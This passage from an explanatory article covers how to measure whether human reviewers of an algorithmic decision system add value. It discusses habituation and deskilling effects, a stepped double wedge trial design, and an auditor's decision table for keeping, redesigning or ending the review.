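| Sees it now for the first time | 86% |
| Has seen it throughout | 82% |
| Saw it until now, then lost it | 77% |

The *immediate effect* of the score is a gain of 6 percentage points, from 80% to 86%. The *habituation effect*, from repeated use, is a loss of 4 points, from 86% to 82%. Their sum, the *global effect*, is the 2 points the agency gains by giving everyone the score all the time. The *skilling effect* is a loss of 3 points. Without the score, reviewers who had relied on it reach 77%, compared with 80% for those who never had it.

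A trial that measured only the global effect would find a small benefit and miss the larger one the agency was losing. It also wouldn't show what might happen if the system broke down. Even the four numbers don't show why the benefit shrank. Reviewers might have followed wrong scores more often or begun to ignore right ones, so Wang and Baiocchi suggest interviewing them too.

Many trials randomly show or hide the score in each case. If reviewers' behaviour changes with use, this gives a biased estimate of the effect of always showing the score, because reviewers who see half the scores develop only part of the change. Suppose an algorithm is right 90% of the time, and constant use makes reviewers 20 percentage points more likely to agree with it, whether it is right or wrong. This habit raises their accuracy by 20 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 16 points. A trial that shows them half the scores eventually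 captures only 8 of those points. If reviewers instead grow tired of alerts and ignore good advice, the trial makes the algorithm look better than it will be in constant use.

To avoid this bias, Wang and Baiocchi propose a "stepped double wedge" design, which randomly assigns each reviewer to a schedule. Some reviewers always see the score, some never see it, some start without it and gain it at different times, and the rest start with it and lose it at different times. On every date after the first, the study includes reviewers with each of the four kinds of experience in the table.

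This design needs many reviewers. Five time periods require ten schedules, so an agency with ten reviewers would have one person on each. In one set of simulations, the design needed at least 175 reviewers when the habit was strong, and about 3,700 when it was weak, to estimate the global effect more accurately than randomising each case did. For small groups, Wang and Baiocchi suggest considering a simpler trial in which each reviewer either always or never sees the score. This trial can estimate the global effect but not the other three.

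The design also assumes that reviewers don't influence one another and that the algorithm stays the same. If colleagues discuss the scores, the agency may need to randomise whole offices. An agency too small to randomise can still track the share of seeded errors that reviewers catch. A fall from 80% to 50% over a year would be worth investigating, though it wouldn't prove the cause.

### What an auditor should conclude

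An auditor should set the pass mark before seeing the results. The ICO expects a documented test plan that includes the sampling method, sample size, target accuracy and acceptable tolerance.

The auditor should check the logs first. If reviewers could not change the outcome for a group of cases, or confirmed them without looking at evidence beyond the system's output, the auditor should treat that group as fully automated, as the ICO did with rubber-stamped rejections of job candidates. This applies even if reviewers caught many of the errors in other cases, because those reviews did not help the people in this group.

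For the cases that reviewers do examine, the auditor can compare the errors they correct with those they add, using both ends of each interval. The table applies the catch rate of 67% to 89% from the 50 seeds to 10,000 decisions, and takes the system's error rate as known:

| System's error rate | Wrong-reversal rate | Worst case | Best case | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5% to 2% | 335 corrected, 190 added | 445 corrected, 48 added | Keep the review |
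| 1% | 0.5% to 2% | 67 corrected, 198 added | 89 corrected, 50 added | Redesign and test again |
| 1% | 2% to 4% | 67 corrected, 396 added | 89 corrected, 198 added | End this review |

If some errors do more harm than others, the auditor should compare the total harm instead of the number of errors. The worst case is deliberately severe, since both rates are unlikely to be at the unfavourable ends of their ranges at the same time. But an organisation that wants credit for a safeguard should be able to show that it works even on cautious assumptions.

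In the middle row, the agency might send reviewers only the riskier cases or give them evidence from outside the file. It should set a date for the new test. Otherwise, it could keep a failed review indefinitely by saying it is being redesigned. If the problem lies with one reviewer, the ICO expects a process for re-examining that person's decisions.

In the last row, reviewers change outcomes, so the law may well count the system as decision support, but the reviewers leave people worse off. If the law allows full automation, the agency can remove the review, tell people that the decision is automated and provide a human review afterwards. If the law requires a person, the agency should stop using the system for those decisions until a redesigned review passes the test.
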